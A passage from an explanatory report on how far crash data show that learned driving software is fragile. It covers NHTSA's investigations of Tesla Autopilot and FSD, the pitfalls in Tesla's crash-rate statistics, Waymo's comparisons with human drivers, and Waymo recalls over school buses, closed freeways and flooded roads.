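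The other missing number is the distance driven. The US has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so three deaths would be alarming in 10 million miles of Autopilot use but unremarkable in a billion. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report both crashes and the miles driven with these systems switched on. By 2020, the NTSB had classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable. NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order still did not require manufacturers to report the miles.

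Even a company with all the data may not be able to estimate precisely how often a known failure will recur. When Cruise recalled its fleet to correct the software behind the dragging, it estimated that a similar event with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. This tenfold range covers only one fault.

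## The Tesla Autopilot and FSD record as a whole

Tesla has reported thousands of driver-assistance crashes to NHTSA, and the agency has investigated the company's systems several times. Despite its size, this record doesn't provide the missing count of how often learned control fails on the road, because most of the older cases involve partly hand-written software and drivers who had stopped watching. The newer cases are more relevant to learned control, but there are fewer of them, and NHTSA hasn't finished investigating.

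### Where the reports come from

In June 2021, NHTSA began ordering companies to report crashes involving driver assistance or driverless systems. The current rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a driver-assistance crash on a US public road if it meets two conditions:

- The system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts.
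- Somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed in any vehicle involved, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user.

Until June 2025, a crash also counted if a vehicle needed towing afterwards. For driverless cars it still does.

The duty to report a crash begins when the company learns of it, whether from the car, a customer, a lawsuit or the news. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, many cars with driver assistance record or transmit little, so their manufacturers may never learn of a crash or that the system was on. Teslas transmit more, but mainly after crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the device that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. Only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). NHTSA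 also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's remote data had missed.

Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counted nearly 4,000 reports from Tesla by 1 September 2026, about 85 per cent of the industry's total, and about 700 from all other manufacturers combined. Tesla's monthly numbers were reaching new highs even though the reporting rule had become narrower.

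These counts can't be converted into crash rates without the mileage, which the order still doesn't require. Lambert believes that Tesla's customers drive more miles with driver assistance than any other manufacturer's. The number of paying FSD users also rose by 56 per cent in a year, to 1.48 million in mid-2026, according to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 新浪网.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of the crash. Lambert found that Tesla withholds the description in 99.9 per cent of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Outsiders would need all three items to judge whether a fragile policy caused a crash. They would use the version to check whether the control software was learned, the design domain entry to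 check whether the car was somewhere it was not built for, and the description to find out what the car did.

Journalists can still match some reports to known crashes, as *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) shows, but a match establishes only that the system was on. NHTSA sees the full reports and can demand logs and video, so its investigations are better evidence than the public data.

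### Which functions were learned, and when

Tesla has described its software in engineering presentations and release notes. The share of it that engineers train from data has grown in stages:

| System | Perception | Planning and control |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, 2014–2016 | Partly learned, from the supplier Mobileye | Hand-written |
| Autopilot from late 2016 | Tesla's own neural networks | Hand-written |
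| FSD Beta, 2020–2023 | Neural networks that combine several cameras | Mostly hand-written, with some learned parts |
| FSD from version 12, early 2024 | Part of one end-to-end network | Part of the same network, at first only on city streets |

At its 2021 AI Day, Tesla explained that the FSD planner searched many possible manoeuvres and then refined the best one into a smooth path. In the release notes for version 12, the company announced that a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. Tesla extended the end-to-end approach to motorway driving in late 2024. It announced this change for FSD, not for the simpler Autopilot.

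A crash before 2024 can be evidence of fragile learned perception, but it is much weaker evidence about learned control, because programmers wrote most of the rules that turned the perceived scene into steering and braking.

### The main investigations

Three NHTSA cases cover most of the alleged driving failures:

| Subject | Opened | Cars covered | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and inattentive drivers | August 2021 | 2.03 million | Recall in December 2023; query into the remedy since April 2024 |
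| FSD in glare, fog and dust | October 2024 | 3.2 million | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| FSD at red lights and in oncoming lanes | October 2025 | 2.88 million | Preliminary evaluation in September 2026 |

NHTSA is also examining whether Tesla reports its crashes completely and on time. Two newer NHTSA files, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) and *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), concern the company's driverless taxis.

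### What the Autopilot inquiry found

The Autopilot inquiry began after Teslas had driven into emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier incidents. NHTSA went on to review 956 crashes, up to the end of August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It sorted them as follows:

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
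| The Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver accidentally switched off automatic steering but not speed control | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| There was too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
| The car was using FSD Beta | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the top three rows, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It excluded the 75 FSD Beta crashes along with the remaining crashes, so the best-known Tesla investigation provides almost no evidence about FSD.

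NHTSA had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 cases, for five to ten seconds in 40, for two to five seconds in 42, and for less than two seconds in 8. In a partly different set of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78 per cent didn't steer or steered less than a second before it.

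These numbers are strong evidence that the human fallback failed, but much weaker evidence about the software, because NHTSA measured when a person would have seen the hazard, not whether the car detected it. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to handle some of the hazards, such as the crossing trucks in the two Florida crashes that the NTSB investigated.

Nobody can calculate from these crashes how often Autopilot made a mistake, because the file contains only the errors that drivers missed, and the miss rate is unknown. The 211 crashes would imply about 21,000 dangerous errors if drivers caught 99 of every 100, and about 211,000 if they caught 999 of every 1,000.

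The other two groups, more than half of the 467 crashes, have less to do with perception. On a wet road, the tyres can lose their grip even if the camera detects the lane perfectly. This is a distribution shift in how the car responds. Autopilot's control software was hand-written, so these crashes show that hand-written control can be fragile too.

The accidental switch-offs were a problem with the controls. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough cancelled the automatic steering while the cruise control kept the car moving, and some drivers apparently didn't realise that nobody was steering. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off.

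NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a capable system with weak checks on the driver. Drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's attention requirements but still reacted late or not at all. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved. Other manufacturers' systems allowed the adjustment and then resumed automatically. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

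Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla described the defect as system controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings but agreed to add warnings. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA described the defect as a failure of the neural networks.

### Whether the recall worked

Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

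- an optional setting that lets the driver start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two, and that cancels steering and speed control together if the driver overrides the steering;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways;
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
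- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen of the Model 3 and Model Y.

None of these changes was meant to improve what the cameras recognise. The update had reached 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

NHTSA opened its query into the remedy the day it closed the original inquiry, after finding 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip, and five followed an accidental switch-off. Twenty crashes in under five months is a lower rate than the roughly 18 a month that the same three types averaged in the year to August 2023. This does not establish an improvement, because the count was preliminary, cars received the update at different times, and the letter gives no mileage for either period.

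When the agency's engineers tested the cars with the cabin camera covered, they could not find any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The one-pull setting, which addresses the accidental switch-offs, was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla also changed the closer monitoring after releasing it.

Tesla issued updates outside the recall to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn-only lanes. NHTSA asked why the recall remedy did not include them. The updates may have changed how the system drives, which would make it harder to tell what the recall achieved.

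The agency asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would allow a proper comparison. It has published neither the figures nor a conclusion. The agency aims to finish recall queries within eight months, but this one has been open for more than two and a half years.

### Driving into glare, fog and dust

The reduced-visibility case is more relevant to fragile learned systems. In May 2021, Tesla announced that it was dropping the forward radar from the Model 3 and Model Y, according to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), another Chinese news article. The cars would perceive the road with cameras alone. Tesla also introduced degradation detection, which detects when the car's sensing has become unreliable and warns the driver.

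NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024 to find out whether this function works, after four crash reports, including one on the fatal Arizona crash in sun glare. By March 2026 the case included nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the agency was reviewing six more incidents. On 18 March, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 cars.

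NHTSA already knew of crashes in which the warning was missing or came at the last moment, and it found more in Tesla's answers. It reports that in each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

The perception system and the function meant to detect its failure rely on the same cameras, so the poor images had caused both to fail.

Tesla estimated that its later update might have affected three of the nine incidents, so even the manufacturer did not expect the update to matter in the other six.

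In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that "direct photon counting" eliminates the effects of glare on its cameras. The technique preserves more detail in bright areas by using the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, but it cannot restore detail where direct sunlight has overloaded the sensor. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know which cars had the improved system or when they had received it.

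Nine crashes is a minimum. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA lists no owner complaints in the upgraded case, but that offers little reassurance, because owners are unlikely to notice a missing warning unless something goes wrong afterwards.

The role of the end-to-end network is harder to establish. The fatal crash happened on a motorway in November 2023, before version 12 reached customers. The control software in that car was almost certainly still mostly hand-written, although its perception was learned. The software versions in the other crashes are not public.

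### NHTSA's questions about radar and warnings

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Some of them show that the degradation detection is itself learned. NHTSA asked about two generations of it, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and requested the sizes of their training, validation and test sets and the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust.

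A detector of this kind estimates the probability that the view is impaired and triggers an alert above a chosen threshold. Like the policy it protects, it can be fragile because it may have trained on too few pictures of unusual glare. If engineers lower the threshold, the detector catches more real cases but also gives more false alarms, and drivers may learn to ignore them. The agency has asked how often the detectors produced true and false positives and negatives, which would show how Tesla balanced missed cases against false alarms.

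In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why. A driver who is looking out of the window is more likely to miss a silent alert, even if the detector works perfectly.

The agency has also asked for the tests, messages and reports behind "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla handed over earlier in the investigation. It considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The content is not public, and the title alone doesn't prove that Tesla knew the change was dangerous. 凤凰网 cites earlier reports that engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, overruled them. Musk later wrote in a private message that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but he maintained at the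 time that no satisfactory radar existed.

Radar would not have prevented every crash of this kind. The Teslas in all three fatal Autopilot crashes that the NTSB investigated had radar. But radar should help most in glare, fog and dust, because they affect it much less than they affect a camera.

NHTSA also asked Tesla to assess 15 public statements about FSD by the company or Musk. In one, Tesla wrote that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes such claims has less reason to take over when visibility drops. 新浪网 reports that in December 2025 an administrative judge in California had already found the name "Full Self-Driving" false. The state dropped a planned 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences after the company added "Supervised" to the name and stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

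Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and the company could be fined $27,874 a day for failing to respond. By early December, neither a response from Tesla nor a decision on a recall was public.

### Red lights and oncoming lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD breaking traffic laws, mainly by driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed no one. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

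Some cars had stopped completely at the light and then moved off while it was still red. 新浪网 reports that investigators therefore suspected a wrong decision rather than a failure to detect the signal. A driver may be less prepared for this, because a car that has stopped seems to be responding correctly to the light. But the 58 reports may not have a single cause. Owners also complained that FSD did not recognise signals correctly, according to a Xinhua report on 新浪汽车, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

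Several incidents happened at the same junction in Maryland. State officials helped NHTSA confirm that the problem was repeatable, and Tesla then changed the software for that location. A fragile policy would be expected to produce errors that recur at one place but not at thousands of similar ones. The layout of the lanes or signals there may have supplied a misleading cue. But without the car's internal data, nobody outside Tesla can distinguish this from a wrong map or an error in a hand-written rule.

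Of the three cases, this one is the most likely to involve fully learned control, because by October 2025 FSD had used an end-to-end network in cities for more than a year and a half. It is also at the earliest stage. In December 2025, NHTSA added level crossings, where drivers had reported that FSD did not respond properly to lowering barriers and flashing lights. By mid-2026 the number of reports had grown to about 80. Tesla got an extension until 23 February 2026 to answer NHTSA's questions, saying it had to review about 8,313 records by hand.

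As of 2 September 2026, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, past the agency's eight-month target, and there had been no recall. There is no comparison of how often FSD and human drivers run red lights. To make one, researchers would need to know how many signals FSD handled correctly and how often its supervisors stopped it from running a red light.

### Tesla's published crash rates

Tesla's main reply to its critics is that cars using its systems crash less often. By May 2026, customers had driven more than 10 billion miles with FSD, and Tesla reported one major collision per 5.3 million miles, a lower rate than it gave for average human drivers. At that rate, those miles would have included about 1,900 major collisions. For Autopilot, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles in the third quarter of 2025, compared with one per 993,000 miles in Teslas whose drivers were not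 using it.

The most common objection is that people use driver assistance mostly on easy roads. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers have a serious crash every 3 million miles on motorways and every 600,000 miles on other roads, and that a driver-assistance system has the same rates. If 90 per cent of the system's miles are on motorways, it has one serious crash per 2.1 million miles overall. If people driving without the system drive only 30 per cent of their miles on motorways, they have one per 790,000. The system then looks 2.7 times as safe, although it is no safer on either kind of road. Drivers may also switch it off in bad weather, which would make it look safer still.

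Tesla's figures also depend on how it defines a crash. It usually counts crashes in which an airbag or another explosive restraint deployed. Since airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes, comparing Tesla's count with *all* police-reported crashes would make Teslas look more than five times as safe even if they were no safer. Tesla does count crashes in which the driver switched the system off up to five seconds before impact, but a takeover ten seconds before impact would keep the crash out of its figures.

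Tesla's customers and cars also differ from the average. The cars are newer than most on US roads and have automatic emergency braking, which has improved greatly since 2017 in AAA's track tests. The drivers may include fewer teenagers, who crash far more often than older people. Tesla partly accounts for these differences by comparing Autopilot with other driving in its own cars. This removes much of the difference in vehicles, but not the differences in roads or in when people choose to use the system.

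Human supervision is the most serious limitation of Tesla's record as evidence about fragile policies. Tesla's published rate of one collision per 5.3 million miles measures the software and the driver together. The software alone would have one collision every 53,000 miles if the driver prevents 99 of every 100 it would otherwise cause, or one every 2.65 million miles if the driver prevents half. The published rate is consistent with both, so it cannot show that FSD would be safe without a supervisor.

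The rate is still useful evidence about the supervised product. Ten billion miles at the average US death rate would include more than 100 deaths, and if the cameras and the driver regularly failed together, the failures would probably raise the crash figures. Critics cannot infer a high rate from nearly 4,000 reports or nine crashes in poor visibility. Tesla's unadjusted average is also not enough to show a safety benefit. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks for miles by month, model and driving mode, but those figures would also need to be broken down by road type and weather before they could settle the dispute.

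### Why many similar reports can mislead

On 4 December 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas for sudden acceleration. The petitioner blamed the incidents on an electronic fault that could supposedly make a car speed up when nobody had pressed the accelerator. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the agency found no basis for linking this theory to the incidents. The agency considered the likely cause to be driver error, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake.

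NHTSA analysed 23 incidents, all with a human driving and neither Autopilot nor FSD in use, according to 凤凰网's *查了三年半 还是认为是驾驶员操作失误！美国驳回220万辆特斯拉召回申请* (2026). An earlier review, ending in January 2021, had reached a similar result. In every incident with usable data, the driver pressed the wrong pedal. Many drivers sincerely described the same frightening event, but the records pointed to a cause they had not noticed.

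The same can happen with driver assistance. After a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, federal investigators confirmed the company's account that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

The petition did not concern Tesla's driving software, so its rejection does not clear that software. Driver error also does not always rule out a defect. In the Autopilot inquiry, NHTSA treated predictable inattention as a consequence of the design and obtained a recall. But the agency also denied a petition from a different petitioner, who had argued that the layout of Tesla's controls makes people more likely to press the wrong pedal.

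Pedal records were the deciding evidence in the acceleration cases. The equivalent for the red-light reports would be a log of whether the car had detected the signal, what it planned to do and whether the driver was pressing a pedal. NHTSA has asked Tesla for time-stamped data starting 30 seconds before each violation, including any warning for the driver to take over.

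## Driverless taxis: crash rates and repeated failures

Tesla's published crash rates measure the software and a supervising driver together. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to catch the policy's mistakes, so its crash rate shows more directly how dangerous those mistakes are. Waymo publishes enough data to calculate this rate, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But they have repeatedly passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes.

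### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash. If fatal crashes happen at random, at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of having none is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The chance of no fatal crashes falls to 5 per cent when rn = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. If the true rate r were higher than 3/n, the fleet would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of at least one fatal crash. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the upper 95 per cent limit for the rate, a shortcut called the rule of three.

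The US road death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A driverless fleet would have to drive 273 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below 1.1, or 214 million to show that it is below 1.4.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, they calculated that a fleet would have to drive at least 275 million miles, even if nobody died, to show that it is as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the fleet's death rate is 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. They concluded that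 developers cannot prove safety by test driving alone.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The national death rate is a poor benchmark for those miles because it includes rural roads and freeways, and counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides a closer benchmark. On ordinary streets in four urban areas where Waymo operates, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. For Waymo's rate to be lower by a statistically significant margin, its cars would need to have been in no more than one. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a separate comparison of deaths.

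Less severe crashes are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without such a crash would show a lower rate.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It calculates the human benchmark from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Because crash risk differs between neighbourhoods, it weights the benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most. For the any-injury benchmark, it adds the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It counts every crash regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, including people outside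 its car.

The latest comparison covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The expected number of crashes is how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes with | Expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
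| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| An injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard calculation that treats crashes as independent and the human crash rate as exactly known, so they leave out any error in that rate.

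Single-vehicle crashes would be the clearest sign of a fragile policy that often steered off the road or into parked cars and posts. Waymo's cars had 2 such crashes with injuries, compared with 72 expected. At junctions, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected. The proportional reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, at 88 compared with 169 expected, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

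Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites the first, which covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported ones. The most recent, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary of it reports 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. The overall reduction in injury crashes has stayed close to 80 per cent while the distance has grown almost fortyfold. Journal reviewers have not checked the 271-million-mile update, but it uses the same methods, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

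### Checks by insurers

The main independent check is a study by Teoh and colleagues at the insurer-funded IIHS. Because Waymo has to report scratches that a human driver would never mention to the police, they read the descriptions of 736 driverless-system crashes from all companies and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each one. They found that only 22 per cent would have been reported, including doubtful cases.

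Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without a driver and had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent interval: 60 to 75 per cent). Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89 per cent), based on 14 crashes. The study still depends on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions.

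The results varied by city. Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there in about 555,000 miles. The study also found no reduction in crashes with cyclists. Waymo had only three of these, and the interval runs from 62 per cent fewer than human drivers to almost four times as many. The result therefore does not contradict the reduction in Waymo's larger data set.

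Comparisons between Waymo's taxis and human drivers in San Francisco depend heavily on the human benchmark. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo uses 6.71. The gap is partly due to Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes and probably also to geography, since IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense streets its taxis use. Even with the lower benchmark and a stricter count of Waymo's crashes, the IIHS study finds 76 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, compared with 90 per cent fewer in Waymo's analysis.

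Insurance claims allow a comparison that does not depend on police reports. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Waymo's cars are newer than average, but their age explains little of the difference, since Waymo (2024) reports reductions of 86 and 90 per cent even against cars from 2018 to 2021 with modern safety technology.

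### Objections to the comparison

Average human crash rates include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA (2026) criticised this as too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues accept that a crash rate below that average does not by itself make a system "safe". In simulations, Waymo also compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. Nobody can calculate a real crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. The average is still the right benchmark for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic.

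Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the traffic counts are annual averages. This may make its cars look less safe than they are, since crash rates are higher late at night and 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

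Many robotaxis drive empty between passengers, so their crashes injure fewer people even if the driving is no safer. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 with people on board. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction in injury crashes, because airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too, and airbag crashes fell by as much.

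Waymo also counts a crash only if something touched its car. If a robotaxi stops without good reason and two cars behind it collide with each other, the comparison leaves out the crash. Police data also don't count human drivers who cause a crash without any contact with their own car, but nobody knows whether robotaxis cause more such crashes than human drivers do.

Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff in unusual situations. Waymo says that this help is part of the design and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice. Who prevented a crash makes no difference to a passenger or pedestrian, but it matters for judging whether the learned policies are fragile, because the crash rate reflects the networks combined with hand-written rules, remote staff and a restricted set of roads. The low rate limits how much harm fragility can be causing in this service,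 but it doesn't show that the same networks would be robust elsewhere.

### Tesla, Baidu and other operators

A crash rate for one company cannot be applied to another. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files reports but compares only the mix of crash types, which does not show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

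Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA. These cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over in an emergency. The agency is examining how Tesla certified them. It is also assessing a petition that alleges, with three videos as support, that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA estimates the fleet, including Model Ys, at 1,000 vehicles. It lists no crashes in the petition file, but the file covers only speeding and gives no mileage.

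The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how soon such a fleet could produce useful evidence. At 100 miles a day each, 1,000 cars would cover 14 million miles in about five months. If they had no serious-injury crashes in that time, Tesla could show a lower rate than Waymo's human benchmark, provided that the roads were comparable. To show a fatal crash rate below the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, the same fleet would need almost four years without a fatal crash.

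In China, Baidu reported in late 2025 that its Apollo Go cars had driven more than 140 million kilometres (87 million miles) with nobody at the wheel. To compare their safety with that of human drivers, researchers would need a complete list of the cars' crashes and the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets.

### Stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened the first federal investigation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October 2025, after media reports that a Waymo robotaxi had done this. The incident happened in Georgia, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

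Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long had a function to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do next. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

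A software update had changed how the policy responded to a familiar situation. The buses were the same as before, and the cars had apparently detected them, since the cars slowed or stopped first. Waymo did not say which of the parts involved are learned.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. The Austin school district had meanwhile written to NHTSA about 19 violations since the start of the school year. The Robot Report notes that five came after Waymo assured the district that updates would solve the problem. In one of the 19, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Axios reported that the Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service around schools, and that Waymo declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

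In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* (2026) explains that the agency did so because most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when every car already had the fix.

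This shows that the problem continued, but the fix may still have helped. Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the update, while the period after the update lasted almost a year. The fleet was also driving much more. Waymo's total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period.

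Waymo replies that it has received no citation for passing a school bus since March 2026, as Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. This is also weak evidence, because a citation requires a police officer or a camera, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

The later violations may also have more than one cause. Wilson describes a case in which a human remote assistant in Michigan misidentified a school bus and a violation followed. The assistant was supposed to prevent such errors but contributed to this one, so better driving software alone would not have been enough.

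### Closed freeways and flooded roads

Waymo issued a recall after its cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026. The same error happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, into lanes with active construction.

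Waymo said its software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo's report does not show whether the software relied on a misleading cue, as some learned policies did at simulated construction sites.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. New software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed how it tracks planned closures and expanded remote help, so the cars rely less on what they recognise themselves. It began returning to freeways on 25 June. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so none of this could have affected it.

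On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but kept driving. The fault was therefore in the decision to continue. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it restricted driving from 20 April at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not make the policy better at handling floods, and it works only if forecasts and maps identify the roads at risk.

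### How both findings can be true

A crash rate averaged over all miles contains little information about rare situations, and it excludes violations that don't cause a collision. An example with partly invented numbers shows how large the gap can be.

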